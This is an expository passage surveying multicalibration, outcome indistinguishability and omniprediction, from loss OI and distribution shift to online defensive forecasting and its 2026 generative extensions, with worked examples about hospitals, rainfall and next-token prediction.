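Training one classifier and adjusting its output is not enough. Suppose a patient's risk is $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$ for two measurements $x_1$ and $x_2$. Eastside should treat when $x_2<4x_1$ and Westside when $x_2<\tfrac23x_1$. These boundaries have different slopes, so no single linear score can give both, however the hospitals rescale it or move its cut-off. A predictor that is multicalibrated for $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives nearly optimal decisions at every such threshold.

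Gopalan and colleagues proved that multicalibration gives omniprediction for all convex losses that do not change too steeply. Their version of multicalibration covers rules whose actions can be any number, such as a dose, and requires each rule's action to be almost uncorrelated with the outcome among people with the same prediction.

Among people with prediction $v$, a fraction $v$ have outcome 1. Because the benchmark rule's dose is uncorrelated with the outcome in this group, the average dose is the same for people with outcome 1 and people with outcome 0. For a convex loss, replacing the varied doses within each outcome with their average does not increase the loss. The benchmark rule's loss is therefore at least as high as the loss from giving everyone with this prediction one fixed dose. The best fixed dose is $k_\ell(v)$, which the predictor recommends.

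The argument requires the loss to be convex. Suppose half the people in a slice have outcome 1, and the rule gives each of them a dose of 1/2. Of the people with outcome 0, it gives half a dose of 0 and half a dose of 1. The average dose is 1/2 for both outcomes, so the rule is uncorrelated with the outcome. Let the loss be 0 for these combinations of dose and outcome, and 1 for all others. The rule's loss is then always 0, but any fixed dose has an average loss of at least 1/2. This loss is not convex, because for people with outcome 0 a dose of 1/2 is worse than a dose of 0 or 1.

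### Splitting loss OI into decision OI and hypothesis OI

The three-line argument does not require convexity. In their 2023 paper on loss minimization, Gopalan and colleagues defined loss OI to mean that the distinguisher $u$ has advantage at most $\varepsilon$ for every loss in $\mathcal{L}$ and every rule in $\mathcal{H}$. Loss OI implies omniprediction for any losses, convex or not. The converse fails, as Eastside and the last rule in the table show.

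They split loss OI into two conditions. Decision OI requires the cost of acting on the predictions to be nearly the same in the simulation as in reality, and hypothesis OI requires this for the cost of each benchmark rule:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[\ell(o^*_i,k_\ell(\tilde p_i))]-\mathbb{E}[\ell(\tilde o_i,k_\ell(\tilde p_i))]\bigr|\le\varepsilon_1,\qquad \bigl|\mathbb{E}[\ell(o^*_i,h(i))]-\mathbb{E}[\ell(\tilde o_i,h(i))]\bigr|\le\varepsilon_2.$$

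Since $u$ is the difference between the two losses, the conditions together give loss OI with tolerance $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$.

To relate them to calibration and multiaccuracy, let $\partial\ell(a)=\ell(1,a)-\ell(0,a)$, the amount by which the outcome changes the cost of action $a$. If person $i$ receives action $a_i$, the real and simulated costs differ on average by

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p^*_i-\tilde p_i)\,\partial\ell(a_i)\bigr].$$

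For decision OI, $a_i$ depends only on the prediction, so the condition is a form of calibration. For hypothesis OI, $a_i$ depends only on the record, so the condition is multiaccuracy for the functions $\partial\ell(h(i))$.

At both hospitals, $\partial\ell$ is 0 for treatment and $10,000 for no treatment. Decision OI therefore checks whether the score predicts the right number of infections among the patients left untreated when decisions follow the score. Hypothesis OI checks the same for the patients each rule leaves untreated. The rule "treat men who smoke" leaves 75% of patients untreated. For every 100 patients in the population, the score predicts 32.5 infections among those left untreated by this rule, but 27.5 occur. The difference of 5 infections per 100 patients comes to $500 per patient, which is the gap in the table.

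The second condition is simple for some losses. Linear and logistic regression minimise losses of the form $\ell(o,a)=g(a)-oa$, up to a term that does not depend on the action. For these losses $\partial\ell(a)=-a$, so calibration and multiaccuracy for $\mathcal{H}$ itself are enough for loss OI. For the loss $\tfrac14(o-a)^4$, however, $\partial\ell$ contains the terms $a^2$ and $a^3$, which multicalibration for $\mathcal{H}$ does not control. Gopalan and colleagues construct a perfectly multicalibrated predictor for which the distinguisher based on this loss has an advantage of 4/9.

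When calibration and multiaccuracy suffice, they also take less computation to achieve than multicalibration. Suppose a training method can find a function whose correlation with the current errors is at least $\sigma$ whenever the class contains a sufficiently correlated one. The known algorithm for multicalibration with tolerance $\alpha$ runs this method on the order of $1/(\alpha^2\sigma^4)$ times. Alternating between multiaccuracy corrections and recalibration takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs. With both parameters at 0.1, and ignoring constants, the first takes a million runs and the second a hundred.

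### Loss OI needs both parts, and omniprediction needs neither

In October 2026 Casacuberta and colleagues proved that both of these conditions are necessary for loss OI if the loss has a neutral action and the benchmark class contains every constant rule. A neutral action has the same loss whatever the outcome, so $\partial\ell(a)=0$. For the squared loss it is the action 1/2, which is equally far from 0 and 1.

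At the two hospitals, treatment is neutral. Suppose the score satisfies loss OI with tolerance $100 at Westside. One distinguisher compares the score with the rule "treat everyone", which costs $6,000 per patient in both the simulation and reality. Any gap for this distinguisher must therefore come from the cost of following the score, so decision OI holds with tolerance $100. The cost of any other rule is the cost of following the score plus $u$. Each of these two terms differs by at most $100 between the simulation and reality, so hypothesis OI holds with tolerance $200.

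Assuming a neutral action exists excludes very little. The loss $\ell(o,a)=o$ has no neutral action, but it doesn't depend on the action. For any other loss, subtracting a suitable multiple of the outcome gives it a neutral action without changing which action is best.

Omniprediction doesn't guarantee calibration or multiaccuracy. Casacuberta and colleagues proved that an omnipredictor can be off by 1/4 on the overall average, and getting that average right is a weaker requirement than either.

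Suppose patients have ten yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally common, and a patient is infected exactly when the number of yes answers is odd. Suppose also that each benchmark rule reads only one feature. Half the patients are infected whatever the value of that feature, so predicting 0.5 for everyone is perfectly multicalibrated and therefore an omnipredictor for convex losses. Raising the prediction to 1 for every infected patient and leaving the others at 0.5 makes the average prediction 0.75, although only half the patients are infected.

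The new predictor is still an omnipredictor, because moving a prediction towards the truth never increases the expected loss. If an infected patient's prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a hospital changes its decision only if its treatment threshold lies between these numbers, and then it correctly treats the patient. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that the same is true for other losses by describing losses in terms of concave functions.

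The general proof starts from any perfect omnipredictor with an average absolute error of $\alpha$. Either the predictions that are too high or those that are too low account for at least $\alpha/2$ of this error. Keeping those predictions and replacing the rest with the true probabilities gives an omnipredictor whose average prediction is wrong by at least $\alpha/2$. If no rule in the class can distinguish Nature's outcomes from fair coin tosses, predicting 0.5 for everyone is nearly an omnipredictor with $\alpha=1/2$, so the average can be wrong by 1/4.

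This matters to a hospital that also uses the score to set a budget. With the new predictor, Westside treats every patient with a prediction of 1 and no one else. The predictions imply an average cost of $5,500 per patient, but the actual average is $3,000 because none of the untreated patients are infected. The decisions are excellent, but the budget is almost twice what the hospital needs. Decision OI rules out this mistake, so loss OI is the better requirement for anyone who needs to know in advance what acting on the predictions will cost.

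### When multicalibration is necessary

Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, defined a stronger form of omniprediction, called swap omniprediction, and showed that it is equivalent to a form of multicalibration. Swap omniprediction requires the predictor to do nearly as well as the benchmark rules even when an adversary chooses a different loss and a different rule for each predicted value.

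The smoking predictor fails this test even when the rules use only sex or only smoking. Among patients with a prediction of 0.7, Westside treats everyone at $6,000 each. If it treated only the men, it would pay $6,000 for each man and an average of $5,000 for each woman, or $5,500 per patient overall. Treating only men costs less than following the score for these patients, although it is a bad rule for the whole population.

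For convex losses, swap omniprediction is equivalent to swap multicalibration, in which the worst group may differ from one predicted value to the next. The proof that multicalibration gives omniprediction works separately on each slice, meaning the set of points that receive the same predicted value, so the loss and the benchmark function can differ between slices. In the other direction, if a benchmark function is correlated with the errors in some slice, adding a small multiple of it to the prediction there lowers the squared error. A predictor that cannot be improved this way on any slice must be swap multicalibrated, so meeting this condition for squared error alone is enough to guarantee swap omniprediction for every convex loss.

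Swap multicalibration is only slightly stronger than ordinary multicalibration, and the original 2017 algorithm already achieves it. Together with the 2026 results, this gives the following relationships.

| Guarantee for decisions | Condition on the predictions | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Omniprediction, convex losses | Multicalibration for $\mathcal{H}$ | Sufficient, not necessary |
| Loss OI | A form of calibration, and multiaccuracy for $\partial\ell(h(i))$ | Equivalent, given a neutral action and constant rules |
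| Swap omniprediction, convex losses | Swap multicalibration for $\mathcal{H}$ | Equivalent |
| Swap loss OI, for suitable losses including squared error | Swap multicalibration for $\partial\ell(h(i))$ | Equivalent |

### Good decisions can take less data

Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, showed that omniprediction needs less data than multicalibration. A loss is proper if reporting the true probability minimises it, and any loss becomes proper once the decision-maker acts through $k_\ell$. They use a theorem that every bounded proper loss, apart from technicalities, is a mixture of losses like Eastside's and Westside's with different treatment costs. A score that works for hospitals with every possible treatment cost therefore also works for decision-makers with other bounded losses.

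The benchmark rules must be restricted, because a predictor that competes with every rule must be close to $p^*$ itself. If the record consists of ten numbers and the risk varies smoothly with them, estimating $p^*$ to an average error of 0.1 can take on the order of $10^{12}$ cases.

With $n$ cases and benchmark rules of VC dimension $d$, omniprediction is possible up to an error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is as good as training for a single known loss. Gibbs and Tibshirani proved that calibration and multiaccuracy together cannot in general reach an error below the order of $n^{-2/5}$, even if multiaccuracy concerns only one function, a single real number in the record. Multicalibration is at least as hard as achieving both. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 requires at least 100,000 cases for calibration and multiaccuracy together, compared with 10,000 for omniprediction when $d=1$.

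This is because small calibration errors require many cases for each predicted value, and therefore few distinct predicted values, while multiaccuracy requires the predictions to follow the number in the record closely.

Their own method trains one rule for each of many treatment costs and merges the rules into a score. With only Eastside and Westside, the score is above 0.6 if both rules assign treatment, at most 0.2 if neither does, and between 0.2 and 0.6 if only Eastside's does. If only Westside's rule assigns treatment, the rules contradict each other, since Westside should never treat a patient whom Eastside would not. For these patients the method measures the actual infection rate and uses it to choose the range. Merging two rules this way adds an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the full method reaches the optimal rate without randomised predictions.

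Casacuberta and colleagues point out that the lower bound holds only when the measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which averages absolute errors. Suppose a predictor has 100 values and learns each from 100 cases. If the true rates are near 1/2, each value is off by about 0.04 on average, so the expected calibration error is also about 0.04. But the values are too high about as often as too low, so their errors mostly cancel when a hospital uses them to estimate the number of infections among patients below its threshold. The error in that estimate, as a share of all patients, is typically 0.005 or less.

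A weaker form of calibration, limited to what proper losses require, avoids the extra overhead. Casacuberta and colleagues report that Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) combined it with multiaccuracy in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* to achieve loss OI at the optimal rate. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) uses the same approach to construct a deterministic predictor. Some of its distinguishers check whether the prediction is above a threshold, and others do not depend on the prediction.

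### Doing well for every group

A low average loss can hide bad decisions for a minority. Suppose one linear rule classifies group $S$ perfectly, another classifies group $T$ perfectly, and each does poorly on the other group. If $T$ is much larger, ordinary training may choose the rule for $T$ and do poorly on $S$. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, ask for one predictor whose loss on every group in a collection is close to the best that any benchmark rule achieves on that group. The groups may overlap, so training a separate rule for each would not work.

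For some losses this is impossible. One is the average of the false positive rate, the share of uninfected people classified as infected, and the false negative rate, the share of infected people classified as uninfected. The rule that minimises this loss for a group classifies a person as infected exactly when the person's risk exceeds the group's overall infection rate. Suppose 20% of women and 50% of people over 65 are infected. For a woman over 65 with a risk of 0.3, the best classification is "infected" among women but "uninfected" among people over 65, so no single classification is best for both groups.

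Rothblum and Yona proved that this is essentially the only obstacle. They assume that exactly one prediction minimises the loss for any single person with a known risk. One predictor can then serve every collection of groups with every benchmark class if and only if the best prediction for a person depends only on that person's record and risk. Losses that average over individuals have this property, and so does calibration error, although it isn't an average of individual losses.

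For these losses, they learn the predictor through OI. On simulated outcomes, the best prediction for each person is also best for every group the person belongs to. OI against distinguishers that compare losses within each group then extends this guarantee to real outcomes, as in the three-line argument. It must also be possible to estimate the loss reliably from a large enough sample.

The number of cases needed grows logarithmically with the number of groups and the number of rules. Rothblum and Yona warn that a developer who wants to discriminate could delete the features that identify a group, or choose benchmark rules that are all bad for it. The guarantee would still hold but would be of little use to the group.

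Their theorem fixes one loss in advance. *Omnipredictors*, by Gopalan and colleagues, covers all groups and all the convex losses in its theorem at once by requiring multicalibration for every product of a group and a benchmark rule. With 1,000 groups and 1,000 rules, there are a million such products.

### Moving to a new population

A hospital may also use a score that a developer trained on different patients. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, connected this problem to multicalibration. The learner has records with outcomes from a source population, but records without outcomes from the target population. In a talk on this work, Kim and Kern (2022) gave propensity score reweighting as the common approach. It estimates how common each kind of person is in the target population relative to the source, and weights the source cases accordingly. The approach requires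 a new model for every target.

The alternative is to train one multicalibrated predictor on the source and average its predictions over the records of any target. To see why this can work, let $w(i)$ be the share of people like $i$ in the target divided by their share in the source. If people with the same record have the same risk in both populations, the error in the target average is

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[\,w(i)\,(p^*_i-\tilde p_i)\,]\bigr|.$$

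This is the multiaccuracy error for the function $w$. So if the predictor is multiaccurate for a class containing $w$, its estimate of the target average is correct within the tolerance, even though training used no data from the target.

The smoking predictor shows why the choice of class matters. In a target where 80% of patients smoke, and half of the smokers and half of the non-smokers are men, the true infection rate and the predictor's average are both 62%. They match because $w$ depends only on smoking, and the predictor is right on average for smokers and for non-smokers. In another target, 50% of patients are men who smoke, 20% are women who smoke, 20% are women who do not and 10% are men who do not. The true rate is 66% but the predictor's average is 58%, because $w$ depends on sex and smoking together.

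Multiaccuracy is enough for averages, but decisions in the target population require a stronger guarantee. A predictor that is multicalibrated for $w$ remains calibrated in that population, so hospitals there can keep acting on its predictions with their own thresholds.

The guarantee weakens as the populations grow apart. If some kinds of people are five times as common in the target as in the source, $w$ reaches 5, and a tolerance of 0.01 for functions between 0 and 1 allows an error of 0.05. The guarantee does not cover kinds of people who never appear in the source. The argument also fails if risks change for people with the same record, for example because a new strain of the infection spreads in the target city, and records without outcomes cannot reveal such a change.

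## Generative models for data that arrive in sequence, 2025 to 2026

The online setting allows risks to change over time, as they do when a new strain of an infection spreads. It assumes no distribution behind the cases, so there is no $p^*$ to approximate and no random real case on which to run a distinguisher. Online OI instead compares each distinguisher's average over the sequence of cases that occurred with its average over outcomes simulated from the forecasts.

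*Defensive Generation*, which Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo published in February 2026, gives a definition for outcomes of any type. In round $t$, Nature chooses features $x_t$. The forecaster announces a distribution $\mu_t$ over the possible outcomes, together with a vector $p_t$ of statistics of $\mu_t$, such as its mean. The forecaster may randomise. Nature then reveals the outcome $y_t$. For a distinguisher $f$, which may output any number, the gap after $T$ rounds is

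$$\Bigl|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[f(x_t,p_t,y_t)]-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[f(x_t,p_t,\tilde y_t)]\Bigr|,\qquad \tilde y_t\sim\mu_t.$$

The forecaster satisfies online OI if this gap grows more slowly than $T$ for every $f$ in the class, whatever outcomes Nature chooses. Suppose $f$ outputs 1 when it rains after a forecast above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If 300 forecasts were above 0.5 and they predicted 205 rainy days in total, but it rained on 220 of those days, the gap is 15. Even if Nature drew every outcome from $\mu_t$, chance would typically produce a gap of order $\sqrt T$, so a forecaster can't generally expect a smaller one.

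### Forecasts that correct past errors

The method for achieving this goes back to 2005, when Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, described forecasting as a game against a gambler. In each round the gambler announces a stake $S(p)$ for every forecast $p$ the forecaster might make. The forecaster then chooses $p$, the outcome $y$ arrives, and the gambler gains $S(p)(y-p)$. If $y = 1$ means rain, a positive stake is a bet on rain and a negative stake is a bet against it. The forecasts are refuted if the gambler grows rich.

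If the stake varies continuously with $p$, the forecaster can prevent the gambler from ever gaining. If the stake is zero for some $p$, the forecaster announces that $p$. Otherwise the stake has the same sign for every $p$. The forecaster announces 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative, and the gambler gains nothing under either outcome.

To pass a test, the forecaster imagines a gambler whose stakes are the errors so far. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) begins with a single test, whether the average forecast matches the share of rainy days. Here the stake is the running total of outcomes (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus forecasts. If the total is positive, past forecasts were too low on average, so the forecaster announces 1, and otherwise 0. Starting from a forecast of 0, this rule repeats the previous day's outcome. After $T$ days the average forecast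 is within $1/T$ of the share of rainy days.

These forecasts can be terrible. If dry and rainy days alternate, every forecast after the first is wrong, yet the test detects no problem. A second test that counts rainy days after a forecast of 1 would detect the errors, because simulated outcomes always agree with such forecasts and real ones never do. The quality of the forecasts therefore depends on which tests the method has to satisfy. Perdomo and Recht also stress that the guarantee, like the one for checking rules, concerns the record and not the next forecast.

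With richer tests, the forecasts become sensible. Vovk and colleagues used smooth tests of whether about a fraction $v$ of the bits were 1 when the forecast was near $v$. On 1,000 random bits, the forecasts were almost identical to the share of 1s so far. The researchers then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly during the zeros, because errors accumulated near whatever value the method was forecasting, whereas the share of 1s would still have been about 0.25 after all 1,000 zeros. When the ones began, the forecasts rose but stalled for a while around 0.5.

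### Tests that jump, and a network that changes

Multicalibration sorts forecasts into bins, so its tests are discontinuous at the bin edges. Without continuity, the adversary who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2 is a problem again. After many such days, the accumulated error is positive for forecasts below 1/2 and negative for the others, so no forecast has a stake of zero.

Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2024), in *From Fairness to Infinity*, handle this with very little randomness. If the two stakes are $c$ and $-c$, the forecaster can announce 0.499 or 0.500 with equal probability. The gambler's expected gain is then

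$$\tfrac{c}{2}(y-0.499)-\tfrac{c}{2}(y-0.500)=0.0005\,c,$$

whether or not it rains. Nature may know both values and their probabilities, but not which one the forecaster will draw.

The application is a professional network in which a platform predicts whether two people will be connected at the next step. The network changes constantly, so assuming a fixed distribution would be implausible. The tests can use the two people's demographic groups, the number of contacts they share, the shape of the network around them, or the output of any other model on a list fixed in advance. The algorithm handles infinitely many tests by using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. A kernel defines a family of functions, such as all linear functions or all polynomials of some degree, and gives each a norm, which measures its complexity. The total error for each test is at most a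 constant times the test's norm times $\sqrt T$. The constant can become large if the family has to include many arbitrary yes-or-no tests.

The outcomes may also respond to the forecasts. If the platform recommends pairs with a high predicted probability, the recommendation makes them more likely to connect. The guarantee still holds, because Nature may choose outcomes knowing the forecaster's distribution. But passing the tests is then weaker evidence of insight into the network, since the platform may have made its own forecasts come true.

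### From a single probability to a vector

*Defensive Generation* extends the method to outcomes with many values. Suppose there are $d$ possible outcomes, and write the real one as a vector $z_t$ with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. Let $h(x,p)$ list the values that the test would output for each of the $d$ outcomes. The test's output on the real outcome is then the dot product $h(x_t,p_t)\cdot z_t$, and its average over simulated outcomes is $h(x_t,p_t)\cdot p_t$, where $p_t$ is the list of predicted probabilities. The gap becomes

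$$\Bigl|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(x_t,p_t)\cdot(z_t-p_t)\bigr]\Bigr|.$$

This is a multicalibration error with vectors in place of single probabilities, so a forecaster that keeps it small for every $h$ in a family satisfies online OI for the corresponding tests.

A real-valued outcome has infinitely many possible values, so the method replaces it with a short vector of statistics $s(y)$, such as $y$ and $y^2$, and sets $z_t=s(y_t)$. The tests must be linear in these statistics, which makes them oblivious distinguishers in the sense of the 2022 theory. The forecaster predicts the average of $s(y)$ and then must find a distribution with that average.

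### The problem to solve in each round

The vector version needs a counterpart of the gambler's stake. It is a vector $S_t(p)$ with one entry per statistic. A positive entry means that past forecasts in similar situations were too low for that statistic, and a negative entry means that they were too high. The new error $z-p$ should not point the same way as the old ones, so the forecaster wants

$$S_t(p)\cdot(z-p)\le 0\quad\text{for every possible } z.$$

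This is a variational inequality. Binary search solves it when there is one statistic, but with many, finding a single suitable $p$ can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, for which no efficient algorithm is known.

An expected variational inequality is a weaker condition, in which the forecaster draws $p$ at random and the inequality has to hold only on average over the draw, up to a small error $\varepsilon_t$. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025) showed in *Expected Variational Inequalities* that this relaxed problem can be solved in polynomial time. One simple method starts from any valid forecast $p$, moves it a little in the direction $S_t(p)$, brings it back to the nearest valid forecast, and repeats this about $t^2$ times. The forecaster then announces one of the visited points at random. This works because the average of $S_t(p)\cdot(z-p)$ over the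 visited points measures how much better the procedure would have done by staying at $z$, and that advantage shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. In a faster method, the number of evaluations of $S_t$ grows only logarithmically with the required precision.

Suitable forecasts were already known to exist. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* had extended the method to outcomes with several classes, and *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits Akimichi Takemura with a 2004 proof covering a very wide range of outcome spaces. The advance in 2026 was an efficient algorithm for infinite families of tests.

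### Why the total error grows as √T

The proof follows one vector, $M_t$, which accumulates the errors of all rounds so far, each weighted by the features of its case. The total error for a test $h$ is at most $\|h\|$ times the length of $M_T$. Squaring the length after each round gives

$$\|M_t\|^2=\|M_{t-1}\|^2+\|\text{new error}\|^2+2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[S_t(p_t)\cdot(z_t-p_t)\bigr].$$

The last term is at most $2\varepsilon_t$, because the forecaster has just solved the inequality. The middle term is at most $GD^2$, where $G$ bounds the size of the kernel and $D$ is the largest distance between two valid forecasts. Adding up the rounds gives

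$$\|M_T\|^2\le GD^2\,T+2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t.$$

If the $\varepsilon_t$ stay below a constant, the length of $M_T$ grows no faster than $\sqrt T$. By a similar argument, a walker who takes 100 one-metre steps, each at a right angle to the line back to the start or partly towards the start, ends up at most ten metres away.

### Predicting the next token

In a language example, $x_t$ is all the text so far and the outcome is the next token from a vocabulary of size $d$. A fixed neural network turns the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, whose squared length is at most $G$. The tests are linear in the embedding. *Defensive Generation* guarantees that the average error of every such test is at most

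$$4\,\|h\|\sqrt{G/T}.$$

For $\|h\|=G=1$ and $T=10{,}000$, the bound is 0.04. The constant is somewhat loose, since the proof above gives about 0.014 if the forecaster solves each round's problem exactly. The vocabulary size affects the running time but not the bound.

For example, suppose one number in the embedding is 1 when the text is computer code and 0 otherwise, and a test outputs 1 when the text is code and the next token is a semicolon. This test has norm 1. Over 10,000 tokens, the number of semicolons in code differs from the number the forecasts imply by at most 400. If 5% of the text is code, there are only 500 code positions, so a limit of 400 is nearly useless. As in the batch setting, small groups need far more data. Bringing the limit down to 0.1 per code position takes 640,000 tokens.

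As with rain, the choice of tests matters. If the tests only count how often each token appears, a model that gives probability 1 to repeating the last token passes almost perfectly. A test that outputs the probability the model gave to the next token would detect the failure, because this probability is always 1 for simulated tokens but not for real ones. The algorithm can include such tests because, with finitely many outcomes, a test can take the whole predicted distribution as input.

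The guarantee also applies only when each simulated token follows real text. It does not cover whole documents written by a language model, because the model then continues its own words, and small errors may lead it to produce text unlike any real text. Cao and Vempala's batch theorem covers continuations of several tokens but assumes ideal training, whereas the online theorem assumes nothing about training or data.

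### Rain in fifty states

Another example forecasts the amount of rain in all 50 US states each day as one joint distribution. The units are chosen so that the vector of 50 amounts has length at most 1. The tests check three things:

- The errors in each state's mean are uncorrelated with every linear function of the day's features, such as pressure and season.
- The same holds for the product of the rainfall in any two states. If storms that hit Massachusetts usually hit Rhode Island too, the model has to reproduce this.
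- The errors in each state's mean are uncorrelated with the forecast means, which catches forecasts that are regularly too extreme.

The average error for tests of norm 1, with features of length at most 1, is below $4\sqrt{3/T}$, which is 0.115 after ten years of daily forecasts. If rain fell equally everywhere on the wettest possible day, each state's value would be 0.14, and the product for any two states would be 0.02. After a decade, the bound therefore barely constrains the means and doesn't constrain the correlations. This is the worst case, and a finer version of the theorem gives a smaller bound when the forecasts are close to the outcomes.

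The simulated weather can also be very unrealistic. The algorithm matches the required means and covariances by putting some probability on the mean and the rest on pairs of points at the edge of the set of allowed outcomes, using at most 101 points in total. For a single state with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the construction gives 0.2 with probability 0.990, 1 with probability 0.006 and −1 with probability 0.004. The mean and variance are correct, but the rainfall is sometimes negative and almost always exactly 0.2. A distinguisher that tested whether the rainfall equalled the forecast mean would have an advantage of about 0.99, but it is not in the class because its output is not linear in $y$ and $y^2$.

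The guarantee depends only on the moments, so a meteorologist could substitute any more realistic distribution with the same moments. Testing higher moments narrows the choice of distribution. In an example about exam scores, the algorithm matches several moments at once in every group of students that a decision tree of a given depth can describe, without listing the groups. A finite list of moments does not determine a distribution, however, and *Defensive Generation* claims no closeness to a true distribution, which may not exist for arbitrary data. In another example, where observations come from a linear system with a hidden state, the forecasts pass linear tests on recent observations, but the algorithm does not recover the system's equations.

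### Stricter measures take much longer

The $\sqrt T$ rate depends on the family of tests having limited complexity. The older measure of calibration adds up the errors separately for each forecast the method makes. Fishelson and Mohri (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* that this amounts to allowing every bounded test that is linear in the outcome and depends on the forecast in any way, however abruptly.

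Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, showed that a forecast over $d$ outcomes can reach an average error of $\varepsilon$ on this measure after about $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. Fishelson and Mohri reduced the number of rounds to $d^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ with a short algorithm that announces a randomly chosen average of past outcomes, weighting recent ones most. If the hidden constant were 1, an error of 0.04 with 1,000 tokens would take $10^{75}$ rounds, compared with 10,000 for the linear tests above. Peng also proved that at least $d^{\Omega(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ rounds are necessary, and *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) proves that in high dimensions the number must grow exponentially in some power of $1/\varepsilon$.

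For a single probability, the difference is smaller but still matters. Dai and Fishelson (2026) gave the first explicit bound on calibration error that grows with an exponent below the classical 2/3 in the number of rounds, $T$, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) shows that no such improvement is possible for multicalibration when groups may depend on the forecast.

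| Requirement on a single probability | Growth of total error | Average error after a million rounds, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed kernel family of tests | $T^{0.5}$ | 0.001 |
| Calibration for every forecast value | between $T^{0.544}$ and $T^{0.663}$ | 0.002 to 0.01 |
| The same within three groups that depend on the forecast | $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms | 0.01 |

The proof for the last row lets the features reveal the true probability of rain each day. A forecaster who reports that probability rounded to a grid faces the same trade-off between rounding errors and chance errors as in the batch setting, and the best grid gives a total error of about $T^{2/3}$. Without groups, a forecaster can do better by misreporting some probabilities so that errors cancel. The three groups are the days when the forecast was clearly too high, clearly too low and about right. Misreporting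 produces errors in the first two groups, and honest forecasts leave the chance errors in the third. Reaching an average error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rounds, the same exponent as for multicalibration from a fixed sample.

### Any learner will do, and the first experiments

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, generalised the method two months later. In each round an ordinary online learning algorithm chooses a test $h_t$, trying to find the one that best exposes the forecaster's errors. The forecaster then solves the expected variational inequality for $h_t$. The regret of the learning algorithm is the amount by which the best fixed test, chosen in hindsight, outdoes its choices. For every test $h$ in the class,

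$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}[h(x_t,p_t)\cdot(y_t-p_t)]\;\le\;\sum_t\mathbb{E}[h_t(x_t,p_t)\cdot(y_t-p_t)]+\text{regret}\;\le\;\sum_t\varepsilon_t+\text{regret}.$$

The first step follows from the definition of regret, and the second from the inequality that the forecaster solved. Any learning algorithm with low regret therefore gives a multicalibrated forecaster. If the algorithm handles delayed or partly observed outcomes, so does the forecaster. Tolerating delays would matter for a hospital predicting five-year survival. Farina and Perdomo also prove a converse, that any efficient method for online multicalibration yields an efficient solver for these inequalities.

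Neither of these papers reports experiments. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) evaluates a simple member of this family on real data. The forecaster uses tests for correlation between its errors and a class of simple predictors, and between its errors and its own forecasts. Noarov and Roth compared it on four binary data streams with earlier methods that each maintain 100 simple learners, and with a combination of four such methods. It had the lowest squared error on the electricity and room occupancy streams, roughly tied with the best on airline data, and was within 0.001 of the combination on bank data. The earlier methods took 20 to 66 times as long per round. On three streams with real-valued outcomes, its mean squared error was 17% to 29% below that of the one rival method tested.

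The experiments support defensive forecasting as a practical way to predict a probability or a mean. They do not test the generative part, in which the forecaster must produce a whole distribution whose samples pass as real.
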